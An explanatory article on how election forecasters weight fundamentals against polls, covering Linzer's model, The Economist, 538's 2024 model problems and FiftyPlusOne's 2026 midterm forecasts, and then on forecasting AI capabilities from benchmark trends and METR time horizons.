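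β_J ~ Normal(fundamentals forecast, 1/τ)

and

β_j ~ Normal(β_(j+1), σ²) for every earlier day j.

The scale is the logit, which turns a share between 0 and 100% into an unbounded number. The forecaster sets τ, but the model estimates σ, the typical size of a daily change, from the polls. Linzer advises against a τ above about 20. Near an even split, a τ of 20 corresponds to a 95% interval of about ±11 points, close to the ±10 that he and Lauderdale later recommended for states.

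### How the weight shifts without a schedule

Nothing in these steps tells the model to trust polls more in October than in June. The shift happens because opinion has less time to change. A simplified version with one electorate and one current poll average makes this visible. Let P be the variance of the fundamentals forecast, v the variance of the poll average's error, and q the variance of one day's change in opinion. With D days left, the poll average differs from the result because of polling error and D daily changes, so its variance as a forecast is v + qD. Inverse-variance weighting, the rule for combining independent forecasts, then gives the polls a weight of

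w = P / (P + v + qD).

As D falls, w rises. Suppose the fundamentals put a candidate at 54% with an SD of 3.5 points, and the polls stay at 50% throughout the campaign. If the poll average has an SD of 1 point and opinion changes with an SD of 0.3 points a day, the forecasts are as follows:

| Days left | Variance of polls as a forecast | Weight on polls | Combined forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 28 | 0.30 | 52.8% |
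| 200 | 19 | 0.39 | 52.4% |
| 100 | 10 | 0.55 | 51.8% |
| 30 | 3.7 | 0.77 | 50.9% |
| 7 | 1.6 | 0.88 | 50.5% |
| 0 | 1 | 0.92 | 50.3% |

The combined forecast falls by 2.5 points even though the polls don't change. With 100 days left, the model predicts that opinion will rise from about 50% to 51.8% by election day. If opinion doesn't rise, that is evidence against the fundamentals forecast.

The weight on polls also rises with more polls, which reduce v, and falls with more volatile opinion, which raises q. Overconfidence in the fundamentals delays the shift to polls. If the forecaster in this example used an SD of 2.6 points instead of 3.5, the polls' weight with 100 days left would be 0.40 instead of 0.55. In Linzer's full model, a very high τ would stop polls from affecting the forecast until just before the election. Either model determines how the weight changes by date, but the forecaster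 still has to judge how reliable the fundamentals are.

Lindsay and Allen (2024), in *A Dynamic Forecast*, estimate the weights more directly from past elections. They predict each state's result from its previous result and polls, using regressions based on polls from the same point in earlier campaigns. When they refit the model closer to the election, the coefficient on polls grows. This method avoids assuming a random walk, but its weights at each lead time depend on how a small number of past campaigns happened to unfold.

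### Testing the model on 2008

Linzer tested his model on the 2008 election by feeding it the state polls from the last six months of the campaign in the order they appeared. He also tried a cruder prior, each state's average Democratic vote over the previous four elections. The next table gives the average error in a state's predicted vote.

| Information used | Time-for-Change prior | Four-election average |
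|---|---|---|
| Prior alone | 3.4 points (early version), 2.6 (late version) | 4.2 points |
| Prior and polls, four months before the election | 3.1 points | 3.2 points |
| Prior and all polls | 1.4 points | 1.4 points |

Four months before the election, the polls had already removed most of the difference between the early Time-for-Change prior and the cruder one. Accuracy improved most in the last six weeks. By election day, the model called every state correctly except Indiana, which Obama narrowly won.

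Indiana also shows why the national component is useful. Two months before the election, Obama was polling slightly above the fundamentals forecast there but below it in most other states. The model treated the widespread shortfall as a temporary national effect that would fade, so it projected that his support would rise in Indiana too. This moved the Indiana forecast further from the fundamentals forecast, which was 5.5 points too low, and closer to the result.

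This test was done in hindsight, on an election that Obama won comfortably. Linzer ran the model live in 2012 on his site, Votamatic (2012). *The Future of Election Forecasting* (Linzer, 2014) recounts that late in the campaign, public poll aggregators agreed that Obama would keep all his 2008 states except Indiana and North Carolina, with Florida too close to call. Most pundits called the race a toss-up, but the aggregators were right. Their late success mainly supports relying on polls at the end of a campaign, and is much weaker evidence about how to weight fundamentals six months earlier.

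### The Economist's model and shared polling errors

Linzer's model treats each poll as a random sample of voters, but polls can also share an error that does not shrink when forecasters average more of them. In 2016, polls in several midwestern states overestimated Hillary Clinton's support by several points, partly because they included too many highly educated voters and did not correct for it. The direction of such errors can change. *How time and pollster history affect U.S. election forecasts* (Branstetter, Chian and colleagues, 2024) found that state polls leaned Republican in 2008 and 2012 and have leaned Democratic since.

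In 2016 a programmer using the name pakremp (2016) published a version of Linzer's model that allowed for correlated polling errors. It also added national polls and corrected for pollsters that consistently favour one party. The Economist's model extended this approach. As Heidemanns, Gelman and Morris (2020), in *An Updated Dynamic Bayesian Forecasting Model for the 2020 Election*, explain, it kept Linzer's central structure, with fundamentals as the prior for election day and a random walk running back from it, but changed how states and polls relate to one another:

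- Opinion moves together more closely in similar states. Linzer's national component had moved every state equally.
- The model adjusts polls for the pollster, the method of interview, and whether they cover likely voters or all adults.
- It compares pollsters that correct for the party balance of their samples with those that do not, and uses the difference to estimate the bias of the second group.
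- It includes state and national polling errors that can affect many polls at once.

The last change affects the weights most near election day. In the simplified example, suppose all the polls share an additional error with an SD of 2 points, which raises v from 1 to 5. With 200 days left, the weight on polls falls only from 0.39 to 0.35, because changes in opinion are the main source of uncertainty. On election day it falls from 0.92 to 0.71. The fundamentals still get over a quarter of the weight then, because the polls could all be wrong in the same direction.

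When Heidemanns and colleagues applied the model retrospectively to the 2016 election, it overestimated Clinton's support in key midwestern states because the polls there were wrong and the model could not predict the direction of their error. But because the model allowed for shared errors, its forecast was less certain than a simple poll average would have been.

Gelman, Hullman and colleagues (2020) point out in *Information, incentives, and goals in election forecasts* that the model also left out uncertainty about how the economic and approval figures available on the day of the forecast might change by November. They expect that including this uncertainty would have lowered Joe Biden's probability of winning in the early forecasts.

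They also describe a test of whether a forecast uses its information fully. The forecast should not move in a predictable direction, even though polls may. If a forecaster in July 1988 expected Bush to gain in the polls, the July forecast should already have included that gain. Surprising news can still change a forecast a great deal, but today's forecast should equal the average of the forecasts that might replace it tomorrow. Statisticians call this the martingale property. A forecast that follows early polls too closely fails the test because anyone who knows the fundamentals can predict which way it will move.

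Election results provide a much weaker check. Gelman and colleagues calculate that if ten independent events each have a 70% chance of happening, the proportion that happen will have a standard error of 14 percentage points. Anything from five to nine successes would be consistent with good calibration. Ten presidential elections take four decades, and although state results add some information, the same national errors affect many states, so 50 state results in each of ten elections do not provide 500 independent tests. Forecasters therefore have to justify their early weights largely by defending the assumptions behind them.

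### Prediction without explanation

Some political scientists object to shifting the weight at all, because they build fundamentals models to test theories of why people vote as they do. By election day, a blended forecast rests almost entirely on polls, which measure a candidate's support but don't explain it. If the fundamentals model predicted 47% and the candidate gets 52%, as the polls showed, the model was off by five points, but the blended forecast may look excellent. A researcher who looks only at the blended forecast has no reason to ask what the theory left out.

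Forecasters who use polls reply that they want the smallest possible error, and near the election a large set of polls is better evidence than a regression on 15 or 18 past results. A researcher testing a theory should instead leave the fundamentals forecast unchanged and compare it with the result. The two aims conflict only if someone publishes the blend and discards its components. Publishing the fundamentals forecast separately until election day serves both aims and builds the record of past errors that forecasters need to set the next election's prior.

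Gelman and colleagues note that polls increasingly reflect the fundamentals as the campaign proceeds. This also weakens the objection, which assumes that the two remain separate kinds of evidence. If voters gradually learn about the economy and the candidates' positions, as Gelman and King proposed, a late poll already includes much of what the fundamentals predicted, along with the effects of anything the fundamentals model left out.

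## What happened when fundamentals and polls disagreed in 2024?

In 2024 G. Elliott Morris, who had worked on The Economist's 2020 model, built a new presidential model for the forecasting site 538. The model was supposed to give polls more weight as the election approached. In June its forecast was slightly closer to the fundamentals than to the polls. In the few weeks after Joe Biden did badly in a debate with Donald Trump, 538's polling average moved 2 points towards Trump, but the model's forecast for Biden improved.

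Nate Silver objected in *Why I don't buy 538's new election model* that the model was barely using the polls. Silver had founded 538 and now ran a rival forecast, Silver Bulletin, which gave Biden a 28% chance of winning, compared with 53% at 538. Biden's former chief of staff, Ron Klain, was citing 538's figure as a reason for Biden to stay in the race.

Silver worked out 538's weights from its national numbers. The polls had Trump ahead by 1.9 points, the fundamentals had Biden winning by 3.3, and the combined forecast had Biden winning by 2.6, which implies a weight of only about 15% on polls. Silver's own model gave polls about 70%. 538 gave the fundamentals most of the weight even though they were the less certain forecast, with a wider published range than the polls.

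### Pennsylvania on 21 July

In August 538 published its own account of the problem, using the model's last forecast for Pennsylvania before Biden withdrew. Trump led the state's polls by 3.9 points, and the fundamentals predicted that Biden would win by 1. Inverse-variance weighting should have given the polls 74% of the weight, for a combined forecast of

0.74 × 3.9 − 0.26 × 1 = 2.6,

or Trump by 2.6 points, with an SD of 7.7. The model's actual forecast was Trump by 0.3, with an SD of 8.3. A weighted average of the two inputs gives that answer only if the polls get about 27%, almost the reverse of the intended weights. If the errors are normal, Trump's chance of winning the state falls from 63% to 51%.

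The stated weights and the combined SD imply SDs of about 9 points for the polls and 15 for the fundamentals. These do not quite match the rest of 538's account, which put the final polling average between Trump +18 and Biden +10. If that is a 95% range, the polls' SD was about 7 and their weight should have been 82%. The calculations below use 9 and 15 because those values reproduce 538's intended forecast.

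### How linking the states changed the weights

The model forecast Pennsylvania together with the other states, the District of Columbia, and the five congressional districts that award their own electoral votes. It estimated how support for three parties would change in all 56 places at once. A covariance matrix with 168 rows and columns, one for each party in each place, recorded how strongly each pair of estimates varied together. On average, if Biden gained a point on the fundamentals in one state's polls, the model predicted that he would gain 0.8 points in the others. Like Linzer's model, it was designed so that polls in one state would inform the forecasts for others.

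538 had taken the matrix from simulations of its fundamentals model and treated it as precise, while the evidence on how far the polls might move by November was sparse and uncertain. 538 concluded that combining the two had pulled the forecast back towards the fundamentals.

Correlated errors can change how much weight polls and fundamentals should get. Suppose ten states each have polls with an error SD of 9 points and a fundamentals forecast with an error SD of 15. In any one state considered alone, the polls should get 74% of the weight. Now suppose the polls are wrong by the same amount in every state, while the fundamentals' errors are independent. Averaging over the ten states cuts the fundamentals' SD to 15/√10, or 4.7 points, but leaves the polls' SD at 9, so the polls' weight in the average drops to 22%. The polls still determine the estimated differences between states, because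 their shared error cancels when one state is subtracted from another.

538's matrix was much less extreme than this, and 538 did not describe the fault in these terms. Still, the example would account for an oddity that Silver found in Wisconsin, where the combined forecast was better for Biden than either of its components:

| | National margin | Wisconsin margin | Wisconsin compared with the nation |
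|---|---|---|---|
| Polls | Trump +1.9 | Trump +2.7 | 0.8 points more Republican |
| Fundamentals | Biden +3.3 | Biden +0.2 | 3.1 points more Republican |
| Combined forecast | Biden +2.6 | Biden +1.3 | 1.3 points more Republican |

No weighted average of Trump +2.7 and Biden +0.2 can give Biden +1.3. A reader of the statistician Andrew Gelman's blog suggested that the model's national result came mainly from the fundamentals, and Wisconsin's position relative to the nation mainly from the polls. The table fits that explanation, since the polls get about 13% of the weight in the national column and 78% in the last column.

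538 also tried replacing the correlated movements in the polls with a national shift plus random errors in each state. The problem remained, which suggests the correlations assumed for the polls were not its only cause.

The model had performed as expected in backtests. Silver warned that backtesting often misses design flaws, which appear only when a model runs on a live election, and Gelman agreed. Before launching the replacement, 538 ran it for every day of the 2024 campaign up to that point and checked that the forecast moved sensibly when new polls arrived.

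### Separate forecasts with visible weights

The replacement went live on 23 August, after Kamala Harris had become the Democratic nominee. 538 now ran a polls-only forecast and a fundamentals-only forecast separately, with 10,000 simulations of each, and used stacking to decide what share of the final simulations to take from each set. The weight on polls depended on the date:

| Days before the election | Weight on polls | Implied SD of the polls as a forecast (points) |
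|---|---|---|
| 200 | 65% | 6.6 |
| 69 | 81% | 4.4 |
| 0 | 98.5% | 1.1 |

The last column shows what the polls' SD would have to be for inverse-variance weighting to give the same weights, using 538's SD of 9 points for the fundamentals. These values are close to those from a random walk in which the margin's daily change has an SD of about half a point. The new schedule therefore roughly matched inverse-variance weighting, which the old model should have used.

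The weight reaches 98.5% because 538's weights did not account for the chance that all the polls would be wrong on election day, though its simulations did. By 538's count, state polls had missed the final margin by an average of 4 points in the previous two presidential elections, which corresponds to a standard deviation of about 5 points if the errors are normally distributed. Including that error would cut the polls' election-day weight to about 76%.

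Keeping the forecasts separate let Morris say exactly how much the fundamentals counted in Wisconsin on a given day. It also made the combined forecast less likely to fall outside the range of its two components. 538 could add more models later, perhaps 20 or more, to protect against a bad choice in any one of them.

The new model no longer used polls and fundamentals to inform each other. Unlike the old model, it could not compare them across similar states to estimate how reliable the polls were in one of them. Its forecasts were also less precise. With the Pennsylvania inputs and weights of 74% and 26%, pooling the two distributions gives the same centre as the intended forecast, a Trump lead of 2.6 points, but a standard deviation of 11 points instead of 7.7.

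538 tested the new model on the elections from 2000 to 2020. Candidates with a 70% chance in a state won about 74% of the time, and those with a 30% chance won 22% of the time. 538 conceded that these tests had the benefit of hindsight. In November Trump won the popular vote. The model's forecast of this single event was slightly better than those of the prediction markets Polymarket and Kalshi, with a probability of about 30% compared with about 25%.

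### Silver and Gelman on how far opinion can move

Silver's broader complaint was that 538 treated the fundamentals as a strong prior. He thought the prior should be weak and that forecasters should be eager to discard it once there are enough polls, because presidential elections provide so little data for testing it. He added that models based only on fundamentals had done little better than guessing at predicting new elections and could not account for something like Biden's age.

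Gelman (2024), in *My comments on Nate Silver’s comments on the Fivethirtyeight election forecast*, replied that the two fundamentals forecasts hardly differed. Silver's had Biden winning the popular vote by 2.5 points and 538's by 3.3, a difference of 0.4 points in Biden's share of the vote. All the forecasters agreed that a prior should matter less as data accumulate. Gelman thought the main question was how much opinion could still change before November.

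Silver calls this movement "drift" and the gap between the final polls and the result "error". He argued that drift had shrunk because polarisation left few voters open to persuasion, and that 538 overestimated it by using polls going back to 1948, many of them noisy state polls. Gelman accepted that this view was reasonable. The 538 model allowed for a swing as large as the one against Michael Dukakis in 1988. Silver's model and The Economist's, which gave Trump a 75% chance, assumed that opinion would stay within the narrow range of recent campaigns.

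The assumed daily drift in opinion has a large effect on the weights. On 21 July, 107 days before the election, the random walk that roughly matches 538's August schedule would give the polls 74% of the weight. If opinion moved half as much each day, they would get 91%. The scarcity of past elections does not by itself justify favouring polls, because forecasters have to estimate drift from the same few elections.

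However, drift cannot explain the July forecast. The 74% weight that 538 intended to give polls in Pennsylvania already included a generous allowance for drift. Expecting large swings would explain the wide range of outcomes, but not an effective weight on polls of 27%. Silver was right to suspect a fault in the model, and Gelman himself guessed that the strange state forecasts came from the way the model linked the states.

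Gelman also noticed that 538's forecasts were unusually wide under both Silver and Morris. In August 2020, when Silver ran the site, its 95% interval for the margin in Florida covered 32 points, while the interval from The Economist, where Morris then worked, covered 22. In July 2024, Morris's interval for Pennsylvania at 538 covered 35 points, and Silver, by then independent, called it too wide. Gelman suggested, as an "offbeat hypothesis", that working for 538 had made each of them more cautious, in which case the weights partly reflected where the forecaster worked.

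### Morris's 2026 model

For the 2026 midterm elections, Morris built another model for the polling site FiftyPlusOne. It forecast 435 House races and 35 Senate races, and kept the separate components of 538's August model. One used polls, another used fundamentals, and a third converted the ratings of expert handicappers, such as the Cook Political Report, into predicted margins.

The fundamentals included each seat's past presidential vote, incumbency, and the candidates' experience and fundraising. In most fundamentals models, a factor like incumbency has the same effect in every election. FiftyPlusOne let each coefficient drift from one election to the next and included the resulting uncertainty in the forecast, citing Lauderdale and Linzer's warning that fundamentals models are overconfident.

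The polls component also included a prediction based on past elections. The president's party has almost always lost ground between the summer and a midterm election, so at the end of July FiftyPlusOne added 1.7 points to the Democrats' expected national margin.

FiftyPlusOne set the weights by how accurately each component had predicted past elections, and adjusted them race by race. Polls got more weight in a race with a dozen recent surveys than in one with none. On election day, a typical House forecast was about half polls, 40% fundamentals and 10% expert ratings. Polls had much less weight than the 98.5% they had in 538's presidential model because most House districts never have a public poll. In those districts, FiftyPlusOne had to estimate what a poll would show from national polls and the district's past votes. Four months before the election, fundamentals had the largest weight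 in both chambers.

The model also responded in two ways to the kind of disagreement that had caused trouble in 2024. First, it gave polls slightly more weight when a race had many of them and they differed sharply from the other components. FiftyPlusOne justified this rule by its success in backtests on Democratic Senate victories in Republican states in 2012. Second, the model widened its range of outcomes when the components disagreed. To estimate how much to widen it, FiftyPlusOne ran the whole system week by week on every election since 2006, recorded about 100,000 errors, and modeled how their size varied with the days remaining, the number of polls and the disagreement among the components.

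FiftyPlusOne also simulated errors shared across the whole country, a region or a group of similar districts. Because the 100,000 past errors came from only about ten elections, it used a distribution that makes large errors more likely when there are few past elections.

In the backtests, the favourite lost in only 83 of 2,129 forecasts, but most congressional seats are safe for one party, which makes their winners easy to predict.

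### How the forecasts did on 3 November 2026

At its launch on 3 August, FiftyPlusOne's *Election forecast* (2026) gave the Democrats an 85% chance of winning the House and a 55% chance of winning the Senate. A few weeks earlier, Decision Desk HQ (2026) had given them 62% and 43%. The Democrats won both chambers. Two days after the vote, Morris (2026) estimated in *FiftyPlusOne first among forecasters in calling 2026 U.S. House election* that they had won 255 to 260 House seats. Stevenson (2026) reports in *Best and worst pollsters in GOP midterms bloodbath* that they won the Senate 56–44.

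FiftyPlusOne's August forecast predicted the right winners but underestimated the size of the victory. Its median was 230 House seats (range 211 to 253) and 51 Senate seats (range 47 to 55), and both results were above the top of the range. The two misses are far from independent, because a single national swing affects both chambers.

The next table gives the final probabilities of a Democratic majority, including one from the pollster Focaldata's *US midterm elections 2026*.

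| Forecaster or market | House | Senate |
|---|---|---|
| Focaldata | 99% | 67% |
| FiftyPlusOne | 98% | 79% |
| Silver Bulletin | 96% | 82% |
| Polymarket | 94.5% | 76% |
| Kalshi | 94% | 75.5% |
| The Economist | 92–93% | about 50% |

Morris graded the forecasts with the Brier score, the squared difference between the probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it did not). Lower scores are better. FiftyPlusOne's 0.0003 for the House was the best of those he tracked, and its 0.043 for the Senate was second to Silver Bulletin's 0.032. But with one result per chamber, the forecaster who gave the winner the highest probability always scores best, so Focaldata's 99% would have beaten FiftyPlusOne on the House.

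The New York Times compared forecasts of individual races over the campaign and ranked FiftyPlusOne first overall, Morris (2026) reports in *The New York Times finds FiftyPlusOne was the most accurate forecaster*. Prediction markets were more accurate on these races in the final days. Political Wire's *How Accurate Were the Prediction Markets?* (2026) quotes the newspaper's explanation that forecasts and polls had become stale by then.

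Opinions of the polls differed. Rothschild (2026), in *Polls missed bigger on the midterms than in 2016*, emphasised that they had understated the Democratic wave. The Guardian, quoted in Political Wire's *Polling Experts Hail ‘Great Night’* (2026), reported that the polls had predicted much of the wave and had badly underestimated the Democrats in only a handful of Senate races. Rothschild was judging the polls on margins, while the Guardian was judging them mostly on winners.

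In the six Senate races that the Cook Political Report rated as toss-ups, Stevenson found that five pollsters' average errors ranged from 2.1 to 7.15 points. Every miss of more than 5 points underestimated the Democrats, who won all six races. If the races had been independent coin tosses, the Democrats would have had a 1 in 64 chance of winning them all. An error common to all the polls makes such a sweep much more likely.

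The 2026 midterms were a poor test of how to weight polls against fundamentals, because both favoured the Democrats. On election day, *US midterms 2026* (Fisher, 2026) noted that the Democrats had won the House in every midterm under a Republican president since 1954 except 2002. The polls also gave them a large lead. When two forecasts agree, changing their weights hardly changes the combined forecast, and if both are too low, any weighted average of them is also too low.

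### How long it would take to compare forecasters

538 estimated that only about 20 past presidential elections had enough polls to build and test a model. In *Assessing the Reliability of Probabilistic US Presidential Election Forecasts May Take Decades*, Grimmer, Knox and Westwood (2024) compared a hypothetical forecaster who picks the winner 75% of the time, as 538 had over the previous four elections, with a pundit who tosses a coin. The forecaster would need 24 elections, or 96 years, to have a 95% chance of having the better record. A forecaster who is right 85% of the time would need 48 years for the same chance.

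Gelman (2024), in *Why are we making probabilistic election forecasts?*, objected that counting only correct winners discards most of the evidence. In 1984 and 1996, forecasters could predict a comfortable victory rather than just name a favourite, and a coin toss would have been a ridiculous forecast. Scoring the predicted margin would show much sooner that forecasters do better than chance. Morris made a similar point and proposed a tougher baseline than a coin toss, namely a pundit who assumes that each state will vote as it did last time.

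But Gelman agreed that accuracy alone cannot identify the best of several reasonable forecasts. A rough calculation supports him even when the forecasters predict vote shares. Suppose one forecaster's errors have a standard deviation of 2.6 points and another's 3.5, and the errors are independent. It would take about 45 elections, or 180 years, for the difference between their records to reach twice its standard error.

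Grimmer and colleagues also give a formula for how much correlated state results add. If a forecaster predicts N states in each of T elections, and ρ is the correlation between being right in one state and being right in another, the estimate of the forecaster's accuracy has a variance of

σ²(1 − ρ)/(N × T) + σ²ρ/T,

where σ² is the variance for a single state. Adding states shrinks only the first term. With 50 states and a correlation of 0.5, an election provides about as much information as two independent races.

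They then simulated future elections on the assumption that 538's 2020 forecast was exactly right. With state-level Brier scores, it would take 84 years to show that The Economist's 2020 forecast was worse, and 56 years to show that 538's outdated 2016 forecast was worse. The real wait would probably be longer, because the simulation assumed that voters and polls would never change.

The shortage of elections also makes it hard to choose between polls and fundamentals. Poll-based forecasts were closer to the popular vote than the average fundamentals forecast in 2008 and 2012, and further from it in 2016 and 2020. Over the four elections, Grimmer and colleagues found average errors of 0.9 points for the poll-based forecasts and 1.0 for the fundamentals. Averaging at least ten models each year helped the fundamentals, but the poll-based forecasts were made weeks or months later, just before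 the vote, which helped them. If the two were equally accurate and their errors independent, each should get half the weight on election day, but 538's August model gave the polls 98.5%. Four elections are too few to rule out either weighting.

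## How well do past trends predict AI capabilities?

AI forecasters get feedback much sooner than election forecasters, because companies release new models every few months and researchers test them on dozens of benchmarks. Since 2024, simple trend lines have predicted results six to twelve months ahead fairly well, though they have more often underestimated results than overestimated them. But several curves fit the same data and give very different forecasts for three years ahead.

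### Why loss is smooth and scores are S-shaped

A language model's loss, which measures how badly it predicts the next piece of a text, falls smoothly as training compute grows. For a model with N parameters trained on D pieces of text, a standard formula is

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β.

E is the loss that would remain with unlimited resources, because text is partly unpredictable. Researchers estimate A, B, α and β from many training runs. If a developer divides the compute C between a larger model and more text in the best way, the formula becomes

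L = E + k/C^γ, where γ = αβ/(α + β).

With a γ of 0.15, for example, every tenfold increase in compute removes about 30% of the avoidable loss. *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues, 2025) uses this relationship to compare models fairly. Developers often train a small model on more text than would give the lowest loss for the same compute, because small models are cheaper to run. The paper therefore replaces each model's actual training compute with the least compute that could have reached the same loss.

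Loss falls smoothly because it averages over many small predictions, while benchmarks are scored only on finished answers. Suppose a model must get all ten steps of a task right. If its success rate on each step rises from 50% to 90%, its chance of finishing the task rises from 0.1% to 35%. At 99% per step, that chance is 90%. Steady improvement on each step therefore produces a benchmark score that stays near zero, climbs steeply and then flattens.

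Forecasters usually describe this shape with the logistic curve, σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)). If x rises by a steady one unit a year, the score goes from 12% to 27%, 50%, 73%, 88% and 95%. The model gains 23 points in each of the two middle years but only 7 in the last.

When every model still scores near zero on a benchmark, it is hard to predict when scores will start rising quickly. Ho and colleagues suspect that their method overestimates the difficulty of the newest benchmarks for this reason. Averages over many tasks are easier to forecast, because scores on different tasks start rising quickly at different times. According to Pimpale and colleagues, David Owen found in 2024 that compute predicts the total score on a large collection of tasks but not the scores on individual tasks.

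### Dates, compute and general capability

The simplest way to forecast a benchmark score is to fit an S-curve to past scores plotted against model release dates. The release date is a proxy for everything that raises scores over time, including compute and algorithms. The forecast fails if either starts improving at a different rate.

A forecaster can predict capabilities from training compute instead of the date. This accounts for how much a developer spends, but a curve fitted to older models misses later algorithmic progress. Most leading developers have also stopped publishing their training compute.

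Two-step methods forecast benchmark scores using a measure of general capability. The forecaster first fits a straight line to predict that measure from date or compute, and then an S-curve to predict the benchmark score from the measure. The second fit can use any model with a score, not just the record-setting models used in the first, so the forecaster has much more data on how general capability translates into a particular score.

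Pimpale and colleagues tried two such measures, PC-1 and the Elo rating from Chatbot Arena. PC-1 is the weighted combination of benchmark scores that best captures the differences between models. It stops being useful once models reach the top of all its benchmarks. Chatbot Arena is a site where people compare two models' answers and vote for the better one. Its Elo ratings have no ceiling, but a model's rating is meaningful only relative to the other models on the site.

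Combining two starting points (date and compute) with three routes (direct, PC-1 and Elo) gives six methods. The paper backtested them on 38 models and six benchmarks of knowledge, reasoning and instruction following. It sorted the models by release date into four groups of about equal size, fitted each method to the oldest group and predicted the next. It then added that group to the data and predicted the one after, repeating this until it reached the newest group. The table shows the typical error (root mean square) for record-setting models, in percentage points.

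| Route to the benchmark score | Starting from release date | Starting from training compute |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | 12.5 | 11.9 |
| Through Elo | 9.5 | 19.7 |
| Through PC-1 | 8.2 | 10.5 |

Forecasts that started from the date improved when they used general capability as an intermediate step. However, a close fit to past data did not guarantee a good forecast of new models. A straight line from compute to Elo fits the full data very well (R² of at least 0.91), but forecasting from compute through Elo was the worst method.

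The differences between the better methods are small given how little evidence there is. Few models set records, and some test periods lasted only two months. An error of 8 points over such short periods doesn't give much reason to trust forecasts several years ahead.

### The forecasts for early 2026

Pimpale and colleagues then forecast three benchmarks for AI agents, which use tools and work through many steps. SWE-bench Verified consists of real software problems, Cybench of cybersecurity challenges, and RE-Bench of research engineering tasks in machine learning. They predicted Elo ratings from dates, then benchmark scores from Elo ratings. They used Elo because ratings were available for almost all leading models.

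The software around a model can matter as much as the model, so the researchers made separate forecasts for their own simple setup and the best public one. Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved about 33% of SWE-bench Verified in the simple setup and 62% in the public one.

| Benchmark | Simple setup, January 2026 | Best public setup, January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 54% | 87% |
| Cybench | 55% | 66% |
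| RE-Bench (1 = human expert) | 0.73 | no forecast |

The forecast for SWE-bench Verified was close but somewhat too high. An S-curve through the forecast's values for January 2026 (87%) and March 2026 (90%) gives about 76% for August 2025. That month, a commenter on the forum thread *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) put the best score at 75% and noted that AI 2027, a scenario of very rapid progress, had required 85%. In November, Anthropic reported 80.9% for Claude Opus 4.5, six points below the forecast for January.

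The paper had warned that its forecasts were likely to be too low, because it fitted its curves mostly to models that predate reasoning models. One possible reason they were too high instead is that the paper set the maximum score at 100%. Ho and colleagues point out that mistakes in a benchmark's questions can make the real maximum lower, and a curve that doesn't account for this will be too high near the top.

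The forecast for RE-Bench may have been too low. It predicted parity with human experts around December 2026, with a 95% interval from August 2025 to May 2033. In March 2026, METR (2026) published success rates for Claude Opus 4.6 on four of the five RE-Bench tasks that it uses to measure time horizons. Opus 4.6 passed between 86% and 100% of its attempts, compared with between 0% and 50% for Opus 4.5, which was released two and a half months earlier. METR counted passes and fails, so these results are not directly comparable with a forecast of 0.73.

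### Forecasting with the Epoch Capabilities Index

The Epoch Capabilities Index also measures general capability, but it does not require every model to be tested on the same benchmarks. To develop the method, Ho and colleagues used 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, leaving out models with scores on three or fewer benchmarks. They fitted each model's capability and each benchmark's difficulty and slope to make the predicted scores as close as possible to the real ones.

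The scores alone do not settle the scale. Adding the same number to every capability and every difficulty would leave all the predictions unchanged. The paper therefore gives one benchmark, WinoGrande, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1, and measures everything else relative to it. On this scale GPT-4 scores 1.60 and GPT-5 scores 2.65. (The published index uses larger numbers.)

The calculation uses no dates, yet the record capability has risen in roughly a straight line, by 0.55 units a year (95% interval 0.45 to 0.67). Extending the line gives about 4.4 units in October 2028. To express this as a time horizon, the paper fitted a conversion to models that METR had also measured:

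time horizon in minutes = exp(3.69 × capability − 4.58).

For GPT-5 this gives about three hours, compared with METR's original measurement of 2 hours 17 minutes. For October 2028 the paper forecasts 17 weeks, with a 95% interval from 2.6 to 30 weeks. Nearly all of that range comes from uncertainty in the slope. After three years, the high and low slopes lead to estimates 0.66 units apart, which converts to an elevenfold difference in task length. The forecast also assumes that a formula fitted to tasks of minutes and hours will hold for tasks of several months.

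A single score for overall capability doesn't show which tasks a model is good at. Claude models did better on SWE-bench Verified than their overall scores predicted, and worse on GeoBench, which uses images. Several Gemini models showed the reverse. A forecast of general capability can therefore be right while a forecast for a particular skill is wrong, especially if developers change what they train for.

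The straight-line forecast has probably been too low so far. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR found Anthropic's progress on the index has been about twice as fast since October 2025 as it was before.

### METR's time-horizon trend

METR's time-horizon trend is the best-known extrapolation in AI. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) found that the 50% time horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and noted that growth might have sped up in 2024. Later that year, METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) extended the method to areas such as self-driving and computer use, and found similar exponential growth but very different time horizons.

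In January 2026, METR (2026) released version 1.1 of the measure. It increased the number of tasks from 170 to 228, and the number that take people at least eight hours from 14 to 31. The new tasks changed the doubling times, shown here in days:

| Models in the trend | Original tasks | Version 1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 | 196 |
| Since 2023 | 165 | 131 |
| Since 2024 | 109 | 89 |

METR's revision of its time-horizon estimates, version 1.1, raised GPT-5's time horizon from 138 to 214 minutes and cut that of one version of GPT-4 from 8.5 to 3.6 minutes. This made the recent trend steeper, although the models had not changed. The choice of starting year matters even more. In version 1.1, the doubling time is less than half as long when the trend starts in 2024 as when it starts in 2019. The trend from 2019 uses old results for the earliest models because METR did not retest them.

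Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, had a time horizon of 320 minutes in version 1.1. Projecting from there with each of the three doubling times gives the following results:

| Doubling time | November 2026 | November 2028 |
|---|---|---|
| 196 days | 19 hours | 256 hours (6 working weeks) |
| 131 days | 37 hours | 1,750 hours (10 working months) |
| 89 days | 92 hours | 27,000 hours (13 working years) |

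*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presents new measurements that METR published on 20 November 2026. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, cites a report that models such as GPT-6 Astra can now complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the doubling time is about 3.6 months. If a working week is 40 hours, the forecast from the 131-day trend was nearly right and the forecast from the 196-day trend was too low by half. The comparison is rough because METR had changed its tasks again and mostly estimated how long the new ones take people.

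The forecaster Ajeya Cotra made a similar forecast in real time on 14 January 2026, when the long-run trend implied a time horizon of somewhat less than 20 hours at the end of the year. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) explains that she raised her median to 24 hours, with an 80th percentile of 40 hours, because recent growth might be faster than the long-run trend. A few weeks later, METR estimated a time horizon of about 12 hours for Opus 4.6. By March, Cotra expected more than 100 hours by the end of the year, if anyone could measure it. The reported time horizon of a working week is above her first median but far below her revised guess.

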